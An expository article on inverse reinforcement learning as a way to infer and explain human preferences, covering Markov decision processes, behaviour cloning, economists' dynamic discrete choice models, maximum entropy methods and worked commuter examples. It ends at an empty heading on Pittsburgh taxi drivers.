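# Inverse reinforcement learning as an explanation of human decisions: interpretability and predictive accuracy

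## Rewards, policies and learning from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a decision maker wants from a record of what they did, such as a taxi driver's routes, a pedestrian's decisions at the kerb or a visitor's path around a museum. The method produces a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number for how much the decision maker wants it. A reward function usually counts as good if someone pursuing those rewards would have behaved much as the decision maker did.

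Inverse reinforcement learning is so named because it reverses reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies a reward and a computer learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. In chess, the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. What a commuter wants from her journey is harder to write down, so researchers try to infer it from the journeys she makes.

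Researchers use the inferred reward function to forecast what a person will do, and they also offer it as the reason she does it. Rusu and Praturu (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report gains in both forecasting and explanation for a model of people moving among the exhibits in a museum room. But a model can forecast well and still explain badly, and understanding how requires examining its parts separately.

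### A commuter's day

A commuter can either cycle to work or take the bus. These are her actions. Her state is everything relevant to the choice: where she is, whether it is raining, the forecast for five o'clock, and where her bicycle is. The state she will face in the evening depends partly on what she does in the morning and partly on chance, such as whether it rains. These changes of state are called transitions, and each has a probability.

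In this example, a bus ride has a reward of 0 for her, a dry bicycle ride 1 and a wet one −5. If she has cycled in and it rains, she can also leave the bicycle at the office overnight and go home by bus, a nuisance with a reward of −4. In the morning she cares a little less about the evening than about the present, so she counts an evening reward at nine tenths of its face value. This reduction is called discounting, and her return is the sum of the day's rewards, with the later ones discounted.

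On a dry morning, cycling in brings 1 and taking the bus brings 0, but if she cycles in, she also has her bicycle with her at five o'clock. A dry evening then brings 1 and a wet one −4, the better of two bad options. With a 20 per cent chance of rain, her expected return from cycling in is 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4) = 1. With a 60 per cent chance, it is 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 4) = −0.8. Going both ways by bus always brings 0, so she cycles in when the chance of rain is 20 per cent and takes the bus when it is 60 per cent. The break-even point is about 42 per cent. A rule like this, which fixes the probability of each action in each situation, is called a policy.

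### The Markov decision process

The formal version of her day is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how she got there. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning, define the process by five objects:

- a set of states, S;
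- a set of actions, A;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the decision maker takes action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which each further step into the future shrinks a reward (economists usually write β).

A policy is then π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, and the return from a sequence of steps is r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) and so on. Write V(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

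$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states to which that action may lead. The commuter's sum was one application of this equation, with the end of the day given a value of zero. V appears on both sides, but the equation has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. A computer can find it by starting from any guess for V, putting that guess into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess and repeating until the values barely change. The best action in each state is the one that attains the maximum.

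### From reward to behaviour and back

The forward problem is to find a policy given a known reward, while the inverse problem is to infer the reward from observed behaviour. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) describes the data for the inverse problem as a log of states, actions and next states, without rewards. His examples include a health economist who observes physicians' treatment decisions and wants to infer how they weigh risk against benefit.

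Suppose an observer logs a few hundred of the commuter's dry mornings and finds that she switches to the bus when the forecast chance of rain passes about 42 per cent. From this threshold the observer can infer something about how her enjoyment of a dry ride compares with her dislike of a wet ride home, though many other sets of reward values would produce the same threshold. The observer can infer nothing from it without an assumption about how she plans. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the general requirement that an IRL algorithm have a behavioural model linking the reward to the policy. An observer who assumed that the commuter considers only the ride in front of her would treat each bus trip on a dry morning as evidence that she dislikes cycling, when in fact she likes cycling and takes the bus to avoid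 a wet ride home.

Rawat and Rust note that the best policy under the Bellman equation generally picks a single action in each state, whereas people in the same recorded state often choose differently. Most current methods therefore give better actions a higher probability without making them certain, usually with a formula called the softmax.

Behaviour cloning predicts behaviour without inferring a reward, by fitting a policy directly to observed actions. Given recorded pairs of states and actions, it adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) writes as maximising the average of log π_θ(a | s) over the record. For the commuter, the output would be something like a table, in which one entry might give a 0.9 probability of taking the bus on a dry morning with a forecast of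 60 per cent. The method does not assume that her choices are good or that she wants anything.

IRL can use the same measure of fit as behavioural cloning, but it considers only policies that follow from some reward under the assumed way of planning. A sufficiently flexible cloned policy can therefore match the observed behaviour at least as closely as any IRL policy. Any benefit of inferring a reward must come from something other than a better fit to the data already collected.

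### Two origins

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) presented three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two of them require complete knowledge of the policy, while the third uses a finite set of observed sequences, the kind of data available to anyone who studies people. Because many rewards fitted, Ng and Russell preferred the one that set the observed policy furthest apart from other policies.

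They had two motives. The first was scientific. If reinforcement learning is a plausible model of how humans and animals learn, then the reward is unknown and researchers have to discover it. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples. The second motive was to build an "agent that can behave successfully in a particular domain" (the paper, quoted by Rawat and Rust). Abbeel and Ng's encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) illustrates this motive with driving, where a good reward has to trade off speed, following distance, lane preference, frequency of lane changes and distance from the kerb. Engineers often spend a great deal of effort adjusting these trade-offs by hand.

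Which rewards are acceptable depends on the motive. An engineer can accept any reward that makes a car drive well, but a scientist who wants to explain a driver's behaviour needs the reward the driver was actually acting on, even if another reward would produce the same driving.

Economists had reached the inverse problem more than a decade earlier in work on dynamic discrete choice, which models people who repeatedly choose among a few options while looking ahead. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the engine and did routine maintenance or paid a large sum for a replacement. Rust's procedure solves the Bellman equation for each candidate set of costs that Zurcher might have had in mind, and keeps the set that makes the recorded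 decisions most probable. The course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* now introduce Rust's model as an inverse reinforcement learning model.

Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead. He compared a discount factor of zero, meaning that Zurcher considered only the current month, with one of 0.9999, and concluded that the data were clear evidence against the short-sighted version. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, reprocessed the raw data, found two types of error in the original analysis, and obtained a p-value of 0.078 instead of 0.053. The p-value is the chance of a difference in fit at least this large if Zurcher had been short-sighted. Both p-values are significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the stricter 5 per cent level. The evidence on how far ahead Zurcher looked is therefore fairly weak, even though this founding example has only one decision maker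 and two options.

Kang proves that a standard dynamic discrete choice model from economics and maximum entropy IRL from machine learning imply the same choice probabilities once their scales match. In maximum entropy IRL, better courses of action are exponentially more likely, but none is certain. The two models differ in how they explain variation in people's choices. In the economic model, each option has a temporary appeal that the person can see but the researcher cannot. In maximum entropy IRL, the person values variety itself. Researchers cannot tell from a log of states and actions which explanation is right, because both models assign every log the same probability.

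### What "interpretable" can mean

Researchers call a reward interpretable on several different grounds, and three questions separate them.

A person can read a model's parts if they are statements such as "a wet ride is five times as bad for her as a dry ride is good". A neural network with a million weights contains no such statement, even if it yields the same numbers.

Those parts can be easy to read without corresponding to anything in the decision maker. For example, the short-sighted observer's finding that the commuter dislikes cycling is clear but wrong.

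*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) lists, as one benefit of a learned reward, that it can be used to evaluate changes to the decision-making environment. Suppose the commuter's employer lets her leave at three, before the rain usually arrives, so that on a day with a 60 per cent forecast for five o'clock her own chance of a wet ride is only 20 per cent. Her reward has not changed, and solving the Bellman equation with the new probability predicts that she cycles. The cloned table still predicts the bus, because its row for a 60 per cent forecast has not changed.

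A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A network that nobody can interpret may correctly forecast the effect of the new working hours, while a short list of weights may be easy to read but wrong about the person.

The question about correspondence applies to more than the reward. A decision mechanism here means a person's reward (what she wants), her beliefs (what she expects to follow from each action) and her planning (how she gets from those to a choice, including how far ahead she looks and how noisily she chooses). Beliefs matter because they may differ from the true transition probabilities. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) models an agent that acts sensibly given its own beliefs about the task, even where they are inaccurate, and tests the method on simulated agents that catch fireflies in virtual reality. Anderson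 and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied human decisions in professional tennis. They could treat a server's reward as known, since winning the game is worth 1 and losing it 0. They then inferred what servers believed about the effect of serving in each direction, and traced poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs. An analyst who assumed the beliefs were accurate would have had to explain the same serves by a peculiar reward.

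### Three tests of accuracy

"Predictive accuracy", like interpretability, can mean more than one thing. One-step accuracy is how well a model predicts a person's next action from a situation they were actually in. Each morning, the tester gives the model the commuter's actual state and compares its prediction with what she did. A wrong prediction on Monday doesn't affect Tuesday's, because the model is given her actual state again on Tuesday.

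Rollout accuracy is how closely a whole sequence generated by the model resembles a real one. The model starts on Monday morning and continues from its own choices. If it is right about each ride nine times in ten and its errors are independent, it will reproduce all ten rides of a working week only about 35 per cent of the time. In practice the errors are seldom independent. If the model wrongly leaves the bicycle at the office on Monday evening, it has to choose on Tuesday from a state the commuter was not in, and the record may contain few choices made from that state. This accumulation of small errors is a well-known weakness of behaviour cloning. Rollout accuracy also depends heavily on how resemblance is measured, because a simulated month may contain the right number of bus trips but put most of them on the wrong days.

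A transfer test checks a model's predictions in an environment that differs from the one in which researchers fitted it. Testing the model on commuters with the new working hours would qualify, whereas testing it on new commuters with the same streets and timetable would only check whether it had merely memorised its data. Field experiments offer a natural transfer test. Rawat and Rust report that Todd and Wolpin (2006) estimated a model on the control group alone and accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group.

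Of these tests, only transfer checks a reward's claims about what people would do under different conditions. High one-step accuracy is weak evidence for any reward, because behaviour cloning is trained to optimise almost exactly that quantity without using a reward.

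## Why infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour

Since inferring a reward does not improve the fit to past choices, the case for it rests on other grounds. The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People act roughly in pursuit of something.
2. A reward function describes that pursuit more briefly than a policy does.
3. When circumstances change, a person's reward function stays the same and their policy does not.
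4. So a reward function recovered from a person's behaviour explains that behaviour, and predicts what they will do in new circumstances.

Much of the argument for inferring a reward goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But they were describing tasks, and there are objections to each premise when the reward function is meant to describe a person.

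### Acting in pursuit of something

For more than half a century, psychologists have documented how people fall short of rationality. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, find it remarkable that IRL still assumes people act at least approximately optimally. Rawat and Rust similarly argue that if the program AlphaZero beats every human player at chess, those players cannot be perfect optimisers.

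Banerjee and colleagues report the defence that the assumption, though false, supports methods that work on large problems and predictions that carry over to new ones. The assumption also does not require the commuter to solve a Bellman equation in her head. She only has to choose what she prefers more often than what she does not, because the softmax formula allows for random mistakes. It does not allow for mistakes that follow a pattern, so an analyst who does not know that a driver has overlooked a patch of ice may conclude that he does not mind driving on it.

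Another worry is that the premise is too easy to satisfy, because every behaviour fits some reward function. Rawat and Rust construct one by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, which makes the model reproduce the behaviour exactly. If every possible behaviour counts as pursuing a reward, saying that a person pursues one does not explain what they do.

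Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the premise into something that evidence can count against. They describe a system in two ways: as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, and as an agent, which optimises some function. Bayes' rule then compares the two descriptions:

$$\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})}{P(\text{device}\mid\text{behaviour})}=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}\times\frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}$$

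The first fraction on the right compares how probable each description makes the observed behaviour. For the agent description, the calculation averages over many possible goals. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), it weights them by a Solomonoff prior, which favours goals that a short program can specify. A goal as complicated as the behaviour it accounts for gets very little weight, so the logarithm recipe gives the agent description no advantage. Orseau and colleagues illustrated this way of testing the premise with an object moving around a small grid, but did not apply it to people.

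Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied IRL to the worm *C. elegans*. They raised worms at 20 °C, placed groups of 80 to 150 on a plate that was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour. Worms raised with food gathered near 20 °C, while starved worms moved away from it. The model fitted to the fed worms gave them a preference for reaching 20 °C and staying there. Worms simulated from that model gathered near 20 °C whether they started at 15, 20 or 25 °C, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the real worms were wandering at random. Random wandering is a weak alternative to test against, since a fixed reflex linking temperature to turning would also explain the behaviour better. But the example does show that pursuit, in the sense IRL needs, does not require a conscious aim.

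### Whether a reward is the shorter description

Four numbers describe the commuter's preferences, while her full policy needs a probability for every combination of forecast, weather and bicycle location. But a rule of thumb can be shorter than the preferences behind it. On dry mornings, for example, she cycles whenever the chance of rain is below about 42 per cent, a rule with only one number. Predicting her behaviour from the four numbers also requires the chance of rain and her discount factor.

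Whether the reward or the best policy is simpler to represent depends on the problem. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) proves this by comparing how large a circuit or neural network must be to represent each part of a decision problem. Some of the paper's problems encode 3-SAT, the puzzle of finding values that make a logical formula true. For these, a network of moderate size with a fixed number of layers can represent the reward and the transitions, but not the best policy. Computing that policy is NP-complete, so no known method can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In another group of problems, the same kind of network can represent the reward, the transitions and the best policy.

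The proof supports the premise less than it might seem to. It treats the reward and the transitions together as the simple object, so a policy should be compared with a whole model of the person's world rather than with the reward alone. Moreover, a commuter can't compute a policy that is too hard for any known algorithm to compute. She will use a shortcut instead, which may be easy to write down.

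A simple description of behaviour can help with prediction as well as being easier to read. Learning a more complicated function usually takes a larger class of candidate functions and therefore more data, as *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes in comparing ways for machines to learn. If a person's reward is simple, a researcher may be able to recover it from fewer observations than they would need to learn a full policy.

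However, a reward function need not be short. Barnes and colleagues inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, in the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. The inferred reward improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, but it has 360 million parameters, far too many for anyone to read as a statement of what travellers want.

### Whether a reward outlasts a change in circumstances

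Copying ought to fail at predicting behaviour in new circumstances, so the argument for inferring a reward depends mostly on the claim that rewards stay the same when circumstances change. In a well-known version of this argument from economics, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models of preferences predict the effects of new government measures better than models that only summarise past behaviour.

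Rawat and Rust illustrate the claim by asking what would happen if Denmark cut its tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world. *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* (Gillingham, Iskhakov, Rust and colleagues, 2022) studies this question. A purely descriptive model would relate car purchases to the tax rate, but the Danish rate had varied too little for past data to show how purchases respond to it.

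A model of preferences can avoid this problem because buyers care about what a car costs them, and costs vary even when the tax rate does not. Suppose a car is priced at 100,000 kroner before tax and the tax rate is 150 per cent. The buyer pays 250,000 kroner, and would pay 200,000 if the rate fell to 100 per cent. The records may include nobody who faced the lower rate, but they include many people who chose between cars whose costs differed by 50,000 kroner. If a buyer cares equally about that sum whether it goes to the dealer or the treasury, her past choices show how she would respond to the tax cut. This relies on the third premise, that the reward attached to money and to newer cars stays the same while the tax changes.

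Gillingham and colleagues estimated preferences of this kind from nearly 39 million observations of Danes keeping, buying and selling cars. Because cheaper new cars change the value of used ones, their model finds the used-car prices at which supply and demand match for each tax rate. In their simulations, cutting the tax on new cars raised total tax revenue. Combining the cut with a higher fuel tax increased welfare, revenue and car ownership, and reduced the age of cars, the amount of driving and carbon dioxide emissions.

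These results are simulations of a reform, and a good fit to choices made under the old tax does not test them. Field experiments like the one Todd and Wolpin used give firmer support. Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues' 2026 model of people reading serialised fiction also passed such a test.

Preferences can themselves depend on circumstances. Yamaguchi and colleagues' worms sought 20 °C when fed but avoided it when starved. A single reward function can represent both preferences if the state includes hunger, but the researcher must then know in advance which circumstances matter and have observed behaviour under each of them.

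Even if a person's actual reward is perfectly stable, the reward a researcher recovers may not carry over to new settings, because the two may differ. Rawat and Rust imagine a self-driving car whose reward is inferred from records of city driving. If that reward reflects features of city traffic as well as the drivers' preferences, the car may drive well in the city and badly in the countryside. A copied policy can fail in the same way.

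### Taking a reward from a kitchen to a salary

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried to apply a reward inferred in one situation to another. In their study, 300 US adults, 190 identifying as White and 110 as Latino, played a cooking game in which two chefs work in adjoining kitchens. A chef scores ten points for each onion soup delivered, and a round lasts one minute. In the first round, the participant's onions were close to the stove. The other chef, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further for its onions and called for help. Participants could leave onions for it on a bridge between the kitchens, which left less time for their own soups. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup (standard deviation 0.28) and White participants 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21), so people varied a good deal within each group.

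The researchers then fitted a reward to each group with a deep version of maximum entropy IRL. The data were 2,958 short sequences, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when the player put it down. A neural network turned 18 numbers describing the game, such as the chef's position and whether there was an onion on the bridge, into a reward. Both groups' rewards assigned a high value to onions in the player's own pot. The Latino group's reward assigned more value than the White group's to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef having one. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that direct copying would also have produced an agent with each group's average behaviour, but they see an advantage in a reward because it can generalise.

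They tested this by rearranging the kitchen in six ways, some of which made sharing easier and some harder. In every layout, without further training, the Latino group's reward assigned a higher value to sharing, relative to cooking, than the White group's did. They then switched to a different task, in which an agent receives a salary, pays unpredictable expenses and decides at each of 100 steps whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent.

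A reward learned from a kitchen game can also be applied to giving away money, which a policy for moving around the kitchen doesn't cover. Someone first has to decide what the onions stand for, and the researchers did this by hand. An onion in the player's own pot became "I have the resource", with a value of 1 for both groups. An onion held by the other chef became "Other agent has the resource", with a value of 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The researchers added a penalty for running out of money, then had a program learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program donated more often with the Latino group's values than with the White group's.

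No people did the donation task, so the study shows that a reward can generate behaviour in a new situation but not that it predicts what people would do there. The direction of the result is also unsurprising, since an agent that gets more reward when another has money will tend to give more away. Oliveira and colleagues propose running the task with Latino and White participants, and they mention one reason the prediction might fail: in an earlier study, Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

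Their own data are also evidence against a fixed reward. In the second round, participants moved to the worse kitchen, where a randomly chosen half had a partner who shared onions. When they returned to the better kitchen for the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as much as they had in the first, while the others barely changed. If sharing reflected a lasting cultural value, it should not double after a minute of help. A researcher could add "has recently received help" to the state, but the reward fitted to the first round contains no number for it.

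### When copying is enough

Banerjee and colleagues say that copying suffices when data are plentiful and new cases resemble the old ones. They cite models of highway driving as a success. Much of everyday life meets both conditions. If the commuter's hours never change and an observer has recorded her mornings for years, a cloned table will have few gaps. The table also uses no theory of how she plans, so a wrong theory cannot make it less accurate. Banerjee and colleagues see a need for stronger assumptions, such as those of IRL, only when data are limited or new cases fall outside the range of the old.

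Copying can also handle some changes in circumstances. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that a descriptive model can predict the effect of a tax if the tax has varied enough in the past to be one of the model's inputs. If the commuter's finishing time had varied from week to week, the observer could have added it to the table as another column and looked up what she does when she leaves at three. Inferring a reward is most useful when a change has no close precedent, but that is also when an error in the reward is hardest to notice beforehand.

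### What a welfare judgement needs

Ramachandran and Amir point out in a 2007 paper on IRL that sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself, for example to find out people's preferences. Suppose the commuter's employer is thinking of closing the bicycle shed, which would force her to take the bus every day. Her behaviour would then be trivial to predict, but whether the closure is a good idea depends partly on how much she would lose. That loss can be calculated from her reward function but not from a table of action probabilities. On a dry morning with a 20 per cent chance of rain, cycling in has an expected return of 1 and the bus 0, so she loses 1. With a 60 per cent chance she loses nothing, because she would have taken the bus anyway.

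An analyst might hope to read such losses from her choice probabilities alone. If she chooses by the softmax formula, with the amount of noise set to 1, then

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

where Q(s, a) is the value to her of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. If she cycles on 73 per cent of mornings of a certain kind and takes the bus on the other 27 per cent, cycling is worth 1 more to her than the bus on those mornings. But the equation only compares options within a single situation. It does not say whether she is better off finishing work at three or at five, or whether a Danish driver is better off under one tax system or another. Those are the comparisons that a welfare judgement makes, and Rawat and Rust argue that they require an estimate of preferences.

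Gillingham and colleagues report a gain in aggregate welfare. Adding up gains and losses across a whole population also requires a common unit. Money can provide one in a model of car buying, although a thousand kroner may matter far more to a poor household than to a rich one. The commuter's loss of 1 can't be converted into money unless her record includes something like a fare. The analyst must also assume that what people try to get is good for them, which no record of their choices can establish.

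### Acting on what people want

Designers of AI systems want to infer rewards for a related reason: a system that helps people has to know what they are trying to achieve. A route planner that copied the commuter would recommend the bus whenever she tends to take it, even on mornings when she has relied on a poor forecast. A planner that knew her reward could combine it with a better forecast and suggest the bicycle. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines this idea as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not initially know what that reward is. The paper offers the game as a definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting an autonomous system to act on the values of the people around it. Oliveira and colleagues would like AI systems to learn a whole community's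 values by observation, much as children do, but warn that such systems could also learn the community's prejudices.

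## Reading preferences from a linear reward

The easiest reward to interpret is a weighted sum of named features, which are measurable properties of a choice such as minutes, dollars or left turns. The analyst lists the features, an algorithm finds a weight for each, and the reward for taking action a in state s is

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta_1 f_1(s,a)+\theta_2 f_2(s,a)+\dots+\theta_K f_K(s,a)$$

Here f₁ might be the number of minutes a road takes and θ₁ the effect of one minute on the reward. Because the reward is linear, each extra minute counts as much as the one before. This is a crude model of most people, but it lets a reader compare two weights to see how much of one thing a person would give up for another.

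### What a minute is worth

Suppose drivers can choose between a slow route and a fast one that saves 10 minutes. Half of them take the fast route when it has a 2-dollar toll, and 73 per cent take it when it costs nothing extra.

The softmax rule turns rewards into probabilities like these. It gives option i, with reward Rᵢ, the probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

With two options, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between their rewards. For the free route, the odds are 0.73 to 0.27 and their logarithm is about 1, so ten minutes are worth about 1 unit of reward, and one minute about 0.1. For the toll route, the odds are even and their logarithm is 0, so the 2 dollars must cancel the 10 minutes, and each dollar lowers the reward by about 0.5. Dividing 0.1 by 0.5 gives a price of 20 cents per minute. Economists call this price willingness to pay, and the lecture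 slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* describe it as generally a ratio of two coefficients.

In a second group of drivers, half also pay the toll, but 88 per cent take the fast route when it is free. The same arithmetic gives weights of 0.2 per minute and 1 per dollar, so a minute is still worth 20 cents. These drivers may care twice as much about time and money as the first group, or they may care the same amount but choose with half as much noise. We cannot tell which from their choices, because adding a noise level σ to the softmax rule only divides every weight by σ. The econometrics text *Multiple Choice* treats the overall scale of the coefficients as not identified, meaning that no amount of data on choices would reveal it. An analyst can read the ratio of the weights directly, but cannot conclude from larger weights that a person's preferences are stronger.

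### Matching feature counts

The toll example has only one decision per trip, whereas a real journey has dozens. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues extended the same rule to whole sequences of actions. They started from feature counts, the totals of each feature along the recorded paths. Their companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model of that driver, given the same starting points and destinations, should on average match those totals.

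Matching these totals is useful because, as Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004, if the driver's true reward is a weighted sum of the features, any model with the same expected counts earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. But very different behaviour can produce the same counts. For example, a model could match the totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip driving in circles until it had covered 136 miles and crossed 12 bridges.

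To choose among the models that match, Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the possibilities. Of all the distributions over paths that reproduce the counts, the one with the highest entropy shows no preference beyond what the counts require. The standard way to find it is to attach a multiplier to each count, which acts as a price for missing the target. Where every action has a certain outcome, as turning onto a road does, the solution is

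$$P(\text{path})=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\text{path})}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where f(path) is the list of feature counts along the path, θ the list of multipliers, and Z(θ) the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the softmax rule again, applied to entire paths, with the multipliers where the reward weights should be.

The derivation therefore uses the weights to match totals and does not establish what anyone wants. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the form of the equations makes it "(somewhat) justified" to read the multipliers as weights of a reward. Reading them as a person's preferences also requires assuming that the person was pursuing a reward made of those features.

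An algorithm finds the weights by repeated correction. At each round it computes the counts that the current weights imply and moves each weight in proportion to the error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,\big(\text{observed counts}-\text{expected counts}\big)$$

where α sets the size of the step. Take 100 free choices and 100 toll choices by the first group of drivers. They saved 730 + 500 = 1,230 minutes and spent 100 dollars. With both weights at zero, the model takes each fast route half the time, which saves 1,000 minutes and costs 100 dollars. It saves too few minutes, so the algorithm raises the weight on minutes. The model then takes the toll route too often and spends too much, so the algorithm pushes the weight on dollars below zero. The corrections stop when both totals match, at about 0.1 and −0.5. These are also the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, since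 for a linear reward the same formula is the gradient of the log-likelihood.

Assigning probabilities to whole paths can give different predictions from assigning them at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin along the same road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. An older method, which applies the softmax separately at each junction, gives the two overlapping routes 25 per cent each and the third 50 per cent. Ziebart and colleagues consider these unequal probabilities a fault, because routes with equal rewards ought to be equally likely. They are less clearly a fault if the two overlapping routes differ by only a block and the driver thinks of them as one.

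### Looking ahead when outcomes are uncertain

Listing every path through a city is impossible, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. The algorithm instead works backwards from the end, as with the Bellman equation. In the version that Gleave and Toyer derive, the equations are

$$Q(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

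and the policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum, hence the name "soft Bellman equation".

On a wet evening when her bicycle is at the office, the commuter can ride home (−5) or leave the bicycle behind (−4). The soft value of that evening is log(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁴), or about −3.69, and she rides home 27 per cent of the time. A dry evening, on which she cycles home, has a value of 1. On a morning with a 60 per cent chance of rain, cycling in is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3.69) ≈ −0.63, compared with 0 for the bus. Under the soft Bellman equation she cycles in on 35 per cent of such mornings, whereas under the ordinary one she always took the bus. When the chance of rain is 20 per cent, the soft equation gives a 74 per cent probability that she cycles in.

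The 2008 method gives a different answer because its formula for uncertain outcomes is an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer explain that the formula in effect lets a decision maker choose a lucky outcome, with a reward penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. For the commuter's 60 per cent forecast, it values the evening at log(0.4 × e¹ + 0.6 × e⁻³·⁶⁹) ≈ 0.10, when the true average is −1.81. However much she hated getting wet, that value could not fall below 1 + log 0.4, or about 0.08. An analyst using this formula could not attribute her bus trips to the rain, and would have to conclude that she does not much like cycling in the dry.

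Ziebart and colleagues corrected the problem in 2010 by maximising causal entropy, which counts the randomness in a person's actions but not in the weather. Researchers still use this principle to choose among policies that match the data. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, applies it to large populations of decision makers.

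### The same formulas from random tastes

Economists derived the soft Bellman equation without mentioning entropy. They assumed that each option has a temporary appeal that the researcher cannot see, which Rawat and Rust write as ε(a) and add to the reward r(s, a). For example, the commuter may want to finish a novel on the bus. She always picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), so her choices look random only to the researcher.

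The probabilities that the researcher sees depend on how the passing tastes vary. If they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the probability of each action is exactly the softmax of Q/σ, where σ is the spread of the tastes. The expected value of her best option is σ log Σ exp(Q/σ), which is the soft value V when σ is 1. A wet evening is worth −3.69 to her, even though neither option is worth more than −4 on average, because her passing tastes sometimes make one of them less bad than usual.

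Entropy enters the model because people who choose an unpopular option usually have a strong passing taste for it. Rawat and Rust show that when a person chooses an action, their average passing taste for it is −σ log π(a | s). With σ at 1, drivers who take the free fast route have an average passing taste of 0.31 for it, while the 27 per cent who take the slow route have an average of 1.31 for theirs. The average across all drivers is 0.58, which is the entropy of their choices. The bonus for variety in maximum entropy IRL therefore equals the average unseen taste for the chosen action in the economic model.

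Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policy, and mention a third interpretation by Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options. A fourth is that people make mistakes. The interpretation matters when deciding what would be good for the drivers. Closing the slow route would harm the 27 per cent if they had reasons for taking it, but would help them if they took it by mistake.

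The economic derivation also shows that the softmax rule assumes tastes follow a Gumbel distribution and are independent from one period to the next. Rawat and Rust call both assumptions restrictive and explain that economists adopt them largely to keep the computation manageable. A commuter with a sore knee will avoid her bicycle for two weeks, but a model that draws her tastes independently each morning cannot represent that.

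### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

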